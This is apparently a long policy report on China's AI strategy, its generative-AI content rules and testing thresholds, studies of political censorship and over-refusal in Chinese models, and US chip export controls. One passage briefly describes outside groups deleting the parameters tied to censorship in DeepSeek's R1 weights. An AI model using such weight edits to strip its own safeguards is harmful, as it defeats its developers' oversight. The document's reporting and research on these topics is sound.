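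Officials mostly describe AI's benefits in economic terms. At a press conference in October 2026, the spokesperson of the National Bureau of Statistics presented AI as a new source of growth that raises demand for chips, servers and smart devices (Liu 2026, *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth*).

Jamestown nevertheless argues that the State Council made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation in the AI Plus programme by building its plans around agents and foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many uses. None of the passages it quotes from the opinions contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. They show an interest in advanced research, including large models for science and new AI-driven research methods. But a government that wanted very useful AI and had no view about AGI could have written the same passages.

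### The AGI phrase in the fifteenth Five-Year Plan

In October 2025, the Party's Central Committee approved a list of priorities for 2026 to 2030 that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as highly authoritative. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, adopted a detailed plan based on this list in March 2026. AI appears 52 times in the new plan, up from six in the previous one, by Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments.

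The disputed phrase, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, is in a section on models and algorithms in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). It means "explore development paths for 通用人工智能", where the term left in Chinese is ambiguous.

English translations therefore differ. Euclera's translation reads "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", although nothing in the Chinese phrase corresponds to "actively". In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates the goal as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo translates it as artificial general intelligence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if one excludes the research topic in the 2017 plan.

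The planners' next sentence gives some support to Costigan. In it, they ask for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to develop together. 通用 plainly means "general-purpose" there, and the planners may have used it in the same sense a few words earlier.

But the phrase probably refers to something beyond current models. Chinese companies were already selling dozens of general-purpose models by March 2026, so planners would have little reason to explore paths to them. The plan's list of frontier research projects also includes, under brain science, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is unlikely to be another chatbot. This doesn't show that the planners meant AI that matches people at most mental work, or that they expect such AI soon.

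Whatever the right translation, "explore" is a weak commitment. Elsewhere in the plan, the government promises 110 million kilowatts of nuclear power and 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G. The chapters on AI contain no comparable figure for compute or model capability. The government promises only to study whether to build (论证建设) "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a company could use to train a frontier model. It uses a similar expression for hydropower on the Nu River, where it has yet to settle on a scheme.

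In their strongest language, the planners call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in computer chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields, but AI models aren't on that list. They also want China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

The plan also includes frontier research. It lists AI first among strategic technologies, ahead of quantum technology and biotechnology. Its research tasks include high-performance AI chips, new model architectures, algorithms whose decisions people can explain, and more efficient training methods. Most of this research would be unnecessary if the government only wanted to install existing models in factories.

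Costigan compares China's five-year and one-year documents, and notes that the government's work report for 2026, which sets out the year's tasks, did not mention AGI. She concludes from the difference that officials consider general AI worth researching but not urgent, and that they have avoided staking the country's future on it. This reading fits the text better than the idea that Beijing is racing to build AGI or that it has no interest in it.

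### "Applications should pull innovation"

The NDRC set out its priorities at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, said that over the next five years China would 以落地应用牵引技术创新, which roughly means using practical applications to drive technological innovation (quoted in Wei and Zou, 2026, *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展*).

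Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) has a fuller version of the statement. The commission will organise projects for particular uses, starting with mining, work at heights and disaster relief. Wang described these jobs as dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult. The government is also building pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. These bases pool compute, models and data and help set standards. The government will also write more detailed plans for each major industry.

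China has more than 30 of these bases, according to Xinhua. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software. It plans to test 20 uses in product design, production control and management, and then offer other companies the solutions that work. The idea is that companies find out what models can't yet do by using them, and that their needs guide the next round of development.

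This order of events differs from the one American frontier laboratories usually expect, in which a sufficiently capable general model comes first and is then useful almost everywhere. Starting with applications gives AGI research no special priority, because a customer such as a mine operator needs a machine that does a few tasks reliably. But demanding applications can lead developers towards more general models. For example, a rescue robot needs broad abilities to work in unfamiliar buildings.

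Wang's department promotes the use of AI, so it emphasises applications. Other parts of the government may put more weight on research. The Five-Year Plan calls for combining technological push with demand pull. In July 2026 the NDRC included both independent innovation and the pull of applications among its five working ideas for AI, according to Securities Times' *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路*.

### Where the money goes

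Spending is a useful second test of priorities, but the figures mix state grants, bank loans and investments meant to earn a profit. Many programmes also pay for several things. The table combines figures from ChinaTalk, Xinhua and DigiChina.

| Purpose | Programme | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Third round of the national semiconductor fund, the "Big Fund" | $47 billion |
| AI research | AI megaproject after the 2017 plan | $300 million |
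| The whole AI industry | Bank of China support programme, launched in January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years |
| Computing | Electricity subsidies for data centres with Chinese chips | Up to half the power costs of some centres |
| Adoption | National pilot bases | More than 30 |

The third round of the Big Fund alone is more than 150 times the size of the AI megaproject. The comparison exaggerates the difference in official interest, since the programmes date from different years and private companies pay for most model development in China. But it shows where leaders thought the state had to step in. It doesn't show whether they want AGI because, as ChinaTalk's sceptic points out, Beijing has economic and military reasons to want its own chips either way.

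The Bank of China programme is the largest and the hardest to classify. It includes equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The money is for robots, low-altitude aviation, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips, data and algorithms. In the ChinaTalk debate, the believer notes that the bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority. The sceptic answers that $28 billion a year is much less than the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data centre project, and that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research.

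The state's computing policy mostly serves many ordinary users. The government is connecting China's eight designated data-centre hubs, including one in Inner Mongolia, in a national network. It wants to send work to data centres with spare capacity, buy or rent computing services, and reduce costs for small and medium-sized companies. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains this as a response to export controls. She argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, but it can get more work out of the chips China already has.

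A network of this kind works well for running finished models and for many small projects. It is less suitable for training a frontier model, which requires a very large number of chips that exchange data quickly and usually sit close together. The ultra-large clusters in the Five-Year Plan would be more useful for training, but the government has committed only to studying them.

The finance ministry has also proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, according to Charles Sun of Yale. He argues that such incentives lead companies to follow national priorities before anyone orders them to. Banks are lending more to technology companies, and some aim to increase these loans by around 30%. But the loans go to all kinds of technology, so they are weak evidence of support for AI.

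Public money reaches the companies that build frontier models. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. These investments weaken the sceptic's argument that nobody in China would make a large bet on AGI. They are weaker evidence of the leadership's aims, because a state fund may simply want a share in a fast-growing company.

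### Two readings of Beijing's aims

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no national project to build it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke likewise wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Top leaders had not made AGI a national target and mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

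Documents from 2026 mostly support this reading. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan prioritizes broad use of practical applications over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Brookings also sees policy as one reason Chinese developers concentrate on efficient, widely used models.

However, some of the sceptic's evidence is now out of date. In early 2025, ChinaTalk could describe AI as one of many technology priorities. A year later, Arcesati describes an "all-in embrace" of AI in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, and thinks Beijing regards it as unlike any other general-purpose technology. She also warns that this enthusiasm doesn't guarantee success.

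The sceptic also argues that China had enough chips for large clusters but lacked the belief in AGI to build them. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they ended up in many small data centres, where they were often little used. The believer replies that China would build large clusters if it had enough advanced chips. The sceptic is right that the state made no serious attempt to concentrate the chips. But the chips already belonged to many owners and differed in quality, so a government that wanted a large cluster could not simply have combined them.

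The sceptic also cites Baidu, which showed a test version of its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to offer it to the public. This is poor evidence for an adoption-first policy, because the wait delayed adoption too. The delay suggests that the leadership puts political control ahead of both goals.

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AI adoption and the pursuit of AGI support each other. In its account, widespread use brings growth and political support, while frontier research gives China control of its own technology and may eventually produce AGI. The Wire China's September 2026 article on Chinese laboratories made a similar objection to treating the two goals as alternatives.

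The objection is reasonable, since a government can spend heavily on adoption and still want AGI. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the models that prompted the article, are better evidence of the laboratories' goals than of Beijing's.

Jamestown's own argument defines AGI too broadly. It counts scientific models, agents and AI-based companies as "AGI-adjacent" or as signs of applied AGI. If the term covers nearly all advanced AI, AGI is obviously central to Chinese policy, but that doesn't contradict the sceptics, who deny that Beijing is urgently trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

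Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years would have strong reasons to concentrate chips and money on it now, while those who thought it was decades away could fund some research and put most of their effort into uses that bring growth sooner. The public record up to December 2026 looks more like the second policy. ChinaTalk's believer argues that Chinese warnings about catastrophic risk imply a belief in very powerful AI. Xi's July 2026 reference to loss of control strengthens that argument, but it doesn't show when he expects such AI to arrive.

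### Evidence that could settle the dispute

ChinaTalk suggested that the signs of a real change would be both a radical concentration of resources and a different tone in public statements. The table applies this idea to more specific evidence.

| Evidence | If adoption comes first | If AGI is an urgent goal | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-large computing clusters | Many companies rent small shares | A few laboratories use whole clusters for long training runs | Planners are studying whether to build them |
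| Numerical targets | Use of devices and agents | Compute or model ability | The main national targets concern use |
| Meaning of 通用人工智能 in official texts | AI that can do various tasks | AI that officials compare with human ability | The 2023 *People's Daily* article chose the broader, weaker meaning |
| Annual work report | Tasks for AI Plus | Specific tasks for AGI | The 2026 report did not mention AGI |

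In 2025, Jamestown predicted that Beijing would soon set more prescriptive targets for compute, model ability and the use of agents. The AI chapters of the Five-Year Plan contain no numerical targets for compute or model ability, although they call for a system to evaluate models. Ministries may still add such targets in later documents, which would be good evidence for Jamestown's view.

How the government uses scarce chips would reveal more about its priorities than official wording, and the same is true of the companies. Adoption and frontier research may help each other over ten years, but in any one month they compete for the same chips. If the government told state data centres to reserve their best chips for one or two laboratories, and accepted slower progress on AI Plus as a result, the adoption-first reading would be much harder to defend. If it bought many more advanced chips and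 divided them among factories, hospitals and small companies, Jamestown would have difficulty explaining why.

This test is less reliable if Chinese leaders expect AGI to come from robots or brain-inspired systems, as the Beijing institute's programme suggests some officials do. Such research might need far fewer chips in one place, and a large programme could look like ordinary support for robotics. Its stated goals and methods would then be better evidence than the size of its computers.

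## How do content rules shape Chinese language models?

Beijing wants people to use AI widely, but it also wants to control the political content AI produces. Before launching a public chatbot in mainland China, a company must train it to avoid forbidden content, test it and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). As a result, Chinese models refuse or evade many questions about Chinese politics that American models answer. There is only weak evidence that censorship also keeps China from developing frontier models.

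### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that customers reach through an API, which lets one program use another.

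Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Its specific bans matter more in practice. A service may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. Article 4 also bans violent, obscene and false content and requires providers to take steps against discrimination. The Measures do not define harm to the nation's image, so companies have to guess where the limit is.

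Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or help people organise, a description broad enough to include any popular chatbot. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing. If a provider later finds illegal content, it must stop producing it, correct the model through further training and report the problem. Regulators can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

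The Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. DeepSeek, for example, could train a model and let its own engineers use it without filing anything. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at Han Kun, explained in *平衡与发展* (2023) that regulators added this explicit exemption after public comments on the April draft. They thought it greatly reduced the burden on companies during development.

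Regulators also relaxed the rule on data. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Under the final text, developers need only take effective measures to improve these qualities in the training data.

The Measures are still the basis for filing, and the CAC cited them again in its November 2026 announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. Regulators have changed the system mostly by adding separate rules. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules for services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That month, the NDRC called for faster work on a general AI law,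 which could change the system more deeply.

### Choosing and cleaning the training data

The Measures don't specify how clean the data must be or how many bad answers are too many. Those figures come from a technical standard. The first version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called TC260-003. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and has the same main thresholds.

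A catalogue of Chinese standards lists the new version as recommended, not mandatory. But its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it. Its drafters include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
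| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine |

Most of these risks would be familiar to a Western company, and nearly all the political ones are in the first group. The list doesn't include biological weapons or loss of control over AI. In the 2024 version, TC260 did tell developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make such weapons, but it set no test for any of this.

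Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, to train a text chatbot, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning mainly content from the first four groups of risks, the company cannot use the source. It must check again after collection, with the same limit.

The company then filters all of its data with keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. Two final checks test whether the filtering worked. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% must be clean.

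Developers may use foreign data, which includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. They must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio. In 2024 TC260 also barred developers from training on information that the authorities block in China. Taken literally, this would have ruled out a large part of the foreign internet. The training data requirements in the 2025 version omit this clause.

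Developers train the model further after pretraining because cleaning the data isn't enough to make it answer as the authorities want. They have people write or label examples of safe answers, have at least one reviewer approve each example, and use the examples to adjust the model. Developers must treat the safety of answers as one of the main measures of the model's quality.

### The test before launch

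Next the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions that could provoke bad answers, covering all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The company has to update all three sets every month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates every week.

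It then draws random samples from the question banks. The table applies the thresholds to two invented models.

| Test | Required | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 risky questions, with people judging the answers | At least 900 clean answers | 930 | 985 |
| 1,000 risky questions, with software judging the answers | At least 900 clean answers | 945 | 990 |
| 300 questions to refuse | At least 285 refusals | 288 | 299 |
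| 300 questions to answer | At most 15 refusals | 12 | 40 |
| Result | All four | Pass | Fail |

Model B produces far less forbidden content than Model A, but it fails because it refuses 13% of the permitted questions. A developer therefore can't pass by making a model refuse everything about China. The model has to discuss China's political system and history acceptably, which gives developers a reason to teach it the official account.

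A model can pass even if people find 70 bad answers in 1,000, because only 90% of its answers have to be acceptable. This is surprisingly tolerant for a censorship system. However, the 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it. A company can't meet it by adding a strict filter to an uncensored model, so some of the censorship has to be in the model's weights.

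The test has an obvious weakness because the company writes its own questions, and an easy set would produce a flattering result. Under the 2024 version, the company could also carry out the assessment itself if the people responsible for the company, its safety work and its legal affairs signed the report. Singer and Sheehan report that, as a check on companies' own tests, specialised CAC teams audited models, concentrating on whether they responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

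Other parts of the standard may have less effect. The CSET translators of the 2025 version doubt, in their introduction, that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Filing and supervision

A company that develops its own model must file it with the national CAC. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model completes a simpler registration with a local office. Both must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

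The CAC approved 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) puts the total at 1,112 by the end of August 2026. The CAC added 133 filings in September and October, including three for AI that runs on phones and one for a service that imitates human interaction, which brought the total to 1,245. By the end of October, local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions.

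These figures show that filing has become routine, but not how long a company waits, because the CAC announces only completed filings. They are also a poor guide to the number of frontier models, since many services are small or serve a single industry.

After launch, a company must monitor what users type and may suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content. It must also repeat its own assessment after every important update. The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In one, from April to July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree.

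### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government had censored elsewhere. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

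Some answers were wrong instead of missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

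The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2025. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English requests that the models refused.

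| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but not with the same petition in a Chinese one. This is good evidence of political censorship, because a merely cautious model should treat both requests the same way. The American models were also more careful about China, so Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation.

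The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organise. They refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising others and 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone.

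Differences between answers in Chinese and English are harder to summarise. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese, but that a model's country of origin mattered much more than the language. Liu and colleagues found that, when asked in Chinese, the Chinese models often sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help instead of openly refusing. Such evasions made up 23% of the answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English, so counting only refusals understates censorship in Chinese.

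Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. The descriptions were more or less favourable depending on the model's region of origin and the language used. The researchers also found a divide between Chinese models aimed at users at home and those aimed at users abroad.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a test that paired 32 sensitive prompts about China with similar ones about the West. For example, it paired the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored only the prompt about China. Refusals are rare on ordinary encyclopaedia topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*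 (2025) reports that DeepSeek's refusal rate on material from Wikipedia was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The topics it refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

None of these studies proves that the Measures caused the refusals, though Pan and Xu have some suggestive evidence. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But ChatGLM also came out of a university research group, which might explain its openness. Chinese models also learn from an internet censored for decades, so they would probably reflect official views to some extent even without rules for AI.

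### The app and the downloaded weights

DeepSeek's app has two layers of censorship, one in the model itself and one in filters on the company's servers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how, for the R1 model, these filters monitor questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply. Someone who downloads R1's weights and runs the model on their own computer avoids the filters but not the censorship in the model.

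An API can also have filters. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports a test of 19 models with 200 prompts based on criticism of China that is common in Western news and human rights reports. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the prompts before Kimi K3 could answer. K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower on the 200 prompts than on harmless political ones. The difference was under 10 points for ten of the 19 models.

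Censorship in the weights varies between models from the same company. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Selecting prompts that R1 tended to censor favours V3 in the comparison, but such a large difference still suggests that much of R1's censorship came from the later stages of its training.

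R1 also appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning with the answers for 99 frequently censored topics. For nearly every topic, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. Filtering the training data evidently did not remove these subjects from the model.

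Because anyone can edit open weights, outside groups have removed much of R1's censorship. One method finds the parameters most closely associated with censorship and deletes them. The edited models answered political questions and kept most of their performance on standard tests.

### Does censorship keep China from the frontier?

The argument that content rules affect Chinese language models begins with the cost of compliance. For a text-only model, people have to check at least 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers to risky questions and 600 answers in the refusal tests. At a minute each, these checks would take one person about 93 hours. The full cost is much higher, because the company also has to filter all its data, write thousands of questions and keep them up to date. This is a bigger burden for a start-up than for Alibaba, but it is almost certainly small compared with the cost of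 training a model with trillions of parameters.

Launch delays, such as Baidu's months-long wait in 2023, reduce a company's revenue and limit what it learns from users. The rapid growth in filings suggests that delays are now a smaller obstacle, though individual companies may still wait a long time. A laboratory can also train its next model while it waits.

Fear of regulation may discourage investors. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to the first quarter of 2025. Singer and Sheehan attribute this to regulatory scrutiny, slow economic growth and geopolitical uncertainty, so it is unclear how much the content rules contributed. Investors have since put billions of dollars into Zhipu and DeepSeek under much the same rules.

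A language model is also harder to censor than a website. A censor can delete a post, but a model can express the same forbidden idea in so many ways that no list of 10,000 keywords will catch them all. One likely response is to make the model refuse too much. Liu and colleagues found that three of the four Chinese models could correctly tell simple criticism from attempts to organise people about 95% of the time, yet refused many requests that involved only criticism. They suggest that developers may be overcautious because a forbidden answer could harm them more than an unnecessary refusal.

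Content rules make the models less useful for some work. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. R1 may also stop reasoning step by step when part of a longer question is politically sensitive. A historian or political analyst would have good reason to choose another model. But such failures matter little in mathematics, programming or scientific research, which count for much more in comparisons of frontier models.

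The authorities also don't need perfect control. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person, while a social media post can reach millions. An occasional forbidden answer about Taiwan therefore threatens the Party less than a viral post does. The 90% threshold is consistent with this view.

The research exemption weakens the argument further, because a laboratory can develop and use a model internally without filing it. The exemption helps less if a company plans to launch the model later. The company will then have to show that its training data met the rules, and replacing data that broke them after pretraining could mean paying for much of the training again. A model that only researchers or government bodies use would avoid this problem, so the Measures would hardly hinder Beijing if it wanted a frontier model mainly for research or military work.

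In the experiments with R1's weights, removing the censorship reportedly left performance on standard tests about the same. If censorship had seriously damaged the model's general ability, performance might have clearly improved, so the result suggests that censorship added after pretraining does little harm to that ability. The experiments can't show what R1 would have learned from text that DeepSeek left out of the training data, because editing the weights doesn't put that text back. For most technical subjects the loss is probably small, since few programming manuals or physics papers contain anything the censors object to.

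Chinese companies have built strong models under these rules, including Kimi K3. They fell further behind the American leaders in the autumn of 2026, but the content rules had not changed enough to explain the wider gap. Censorship could still make every Chinese model slightly worse than it would otherwise be. However, European and Japanese companies work without comparable political censorship and haven't reached the frontier either, so the absence of censorship is not enough to get a company there.

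The rules could become a bigger obstacle if Beijing tightened them. Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese leaders have tended to impose more control when they felt technologically strong and to relax it when they felt behind, as they did with the generative AI rules in 2023. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of that change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a Party expression. If the pattern holds, Beijing would be less likely to tighten the rules if China were far behind the United States.

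Stricter limits on training data would probably harm models more than stricter limits on answers. A developer can teach a finished model to refuse more questions fairly easily. But if regulators sharply lowered the 5% limit or enforced a ban on text from blocked foreign websites, companies might have to discard a lot of useful text along with the political material, and every later stage of training would start from a weaker model.

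## What do US export controls keep from China, and what gets through?

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips directly and make it harder for China to produce its own. But a lot of restricted computing power still gets through. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

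### Which chips and machines need a licence

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends a product abroad. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules, decides on licences and investigates violations. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The Justice Department prosecutes smugglers.

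Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its speed. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The October 2023 rule set the main limit for data-centre chips at 4,800. Slower chips can also need a licence if they are fast for their size, because a company could otherwise link many of them together.

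American law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips and could make similar ones for Chinese designers, so BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a designer it hasn't approved is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a factory can do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

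BIS also restricts chip-making tools, because China could otherwise respond to the controls on finished chips by making its own. The most important tools are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. People Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai thought China was about five years from having a usable one of its own. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the controls make it more expensive to produce them on the scale that frontier models need.

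In December 2024, the US extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. AI chips move huge amounts of data, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

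The United States first restricted particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022, BIS began to control sales of all chips above a certain performance level to any Chinese buyer. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). BIS restricted these chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker one, the H20. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but lifted that restriction in July.

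The Biden administration's last major change was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into tiers and restricted exports of some model weights. In its summary of the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House argued that the world's AI should run on "American rails" and promised simpler licensing for many orders.

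Chip companies and allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster reports that for the next year and a half, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. Not enforcing it left an important gap in the controls, because the rule had taken some limited steps against renting chips to Chinese customers.

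### The H200 decision and the rule on rented chips

From October 2022, the US government by default refused licences to sell the best chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips of that class case by case. The administration also negotiated a 25% share of the revenue, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits.

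The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which argued against such sales, rated the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than any chip Chinese companies could make.

American officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. Officials also approved sales to New Matrix, a company with an empty office at its registered address and ties to a sanctioned investment fund. These cases suggest the reviews were lax, but approval doesn't mean the chips reached China.

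Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent Nvidia's best chips legally, even in an American data centre, because the law covered shipping a chip but not using it over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes it as still before Congress in July.

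On 19 November the administration issued the new rule through BIS without waiting for the law. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

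Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. The operator also needs permission if it starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

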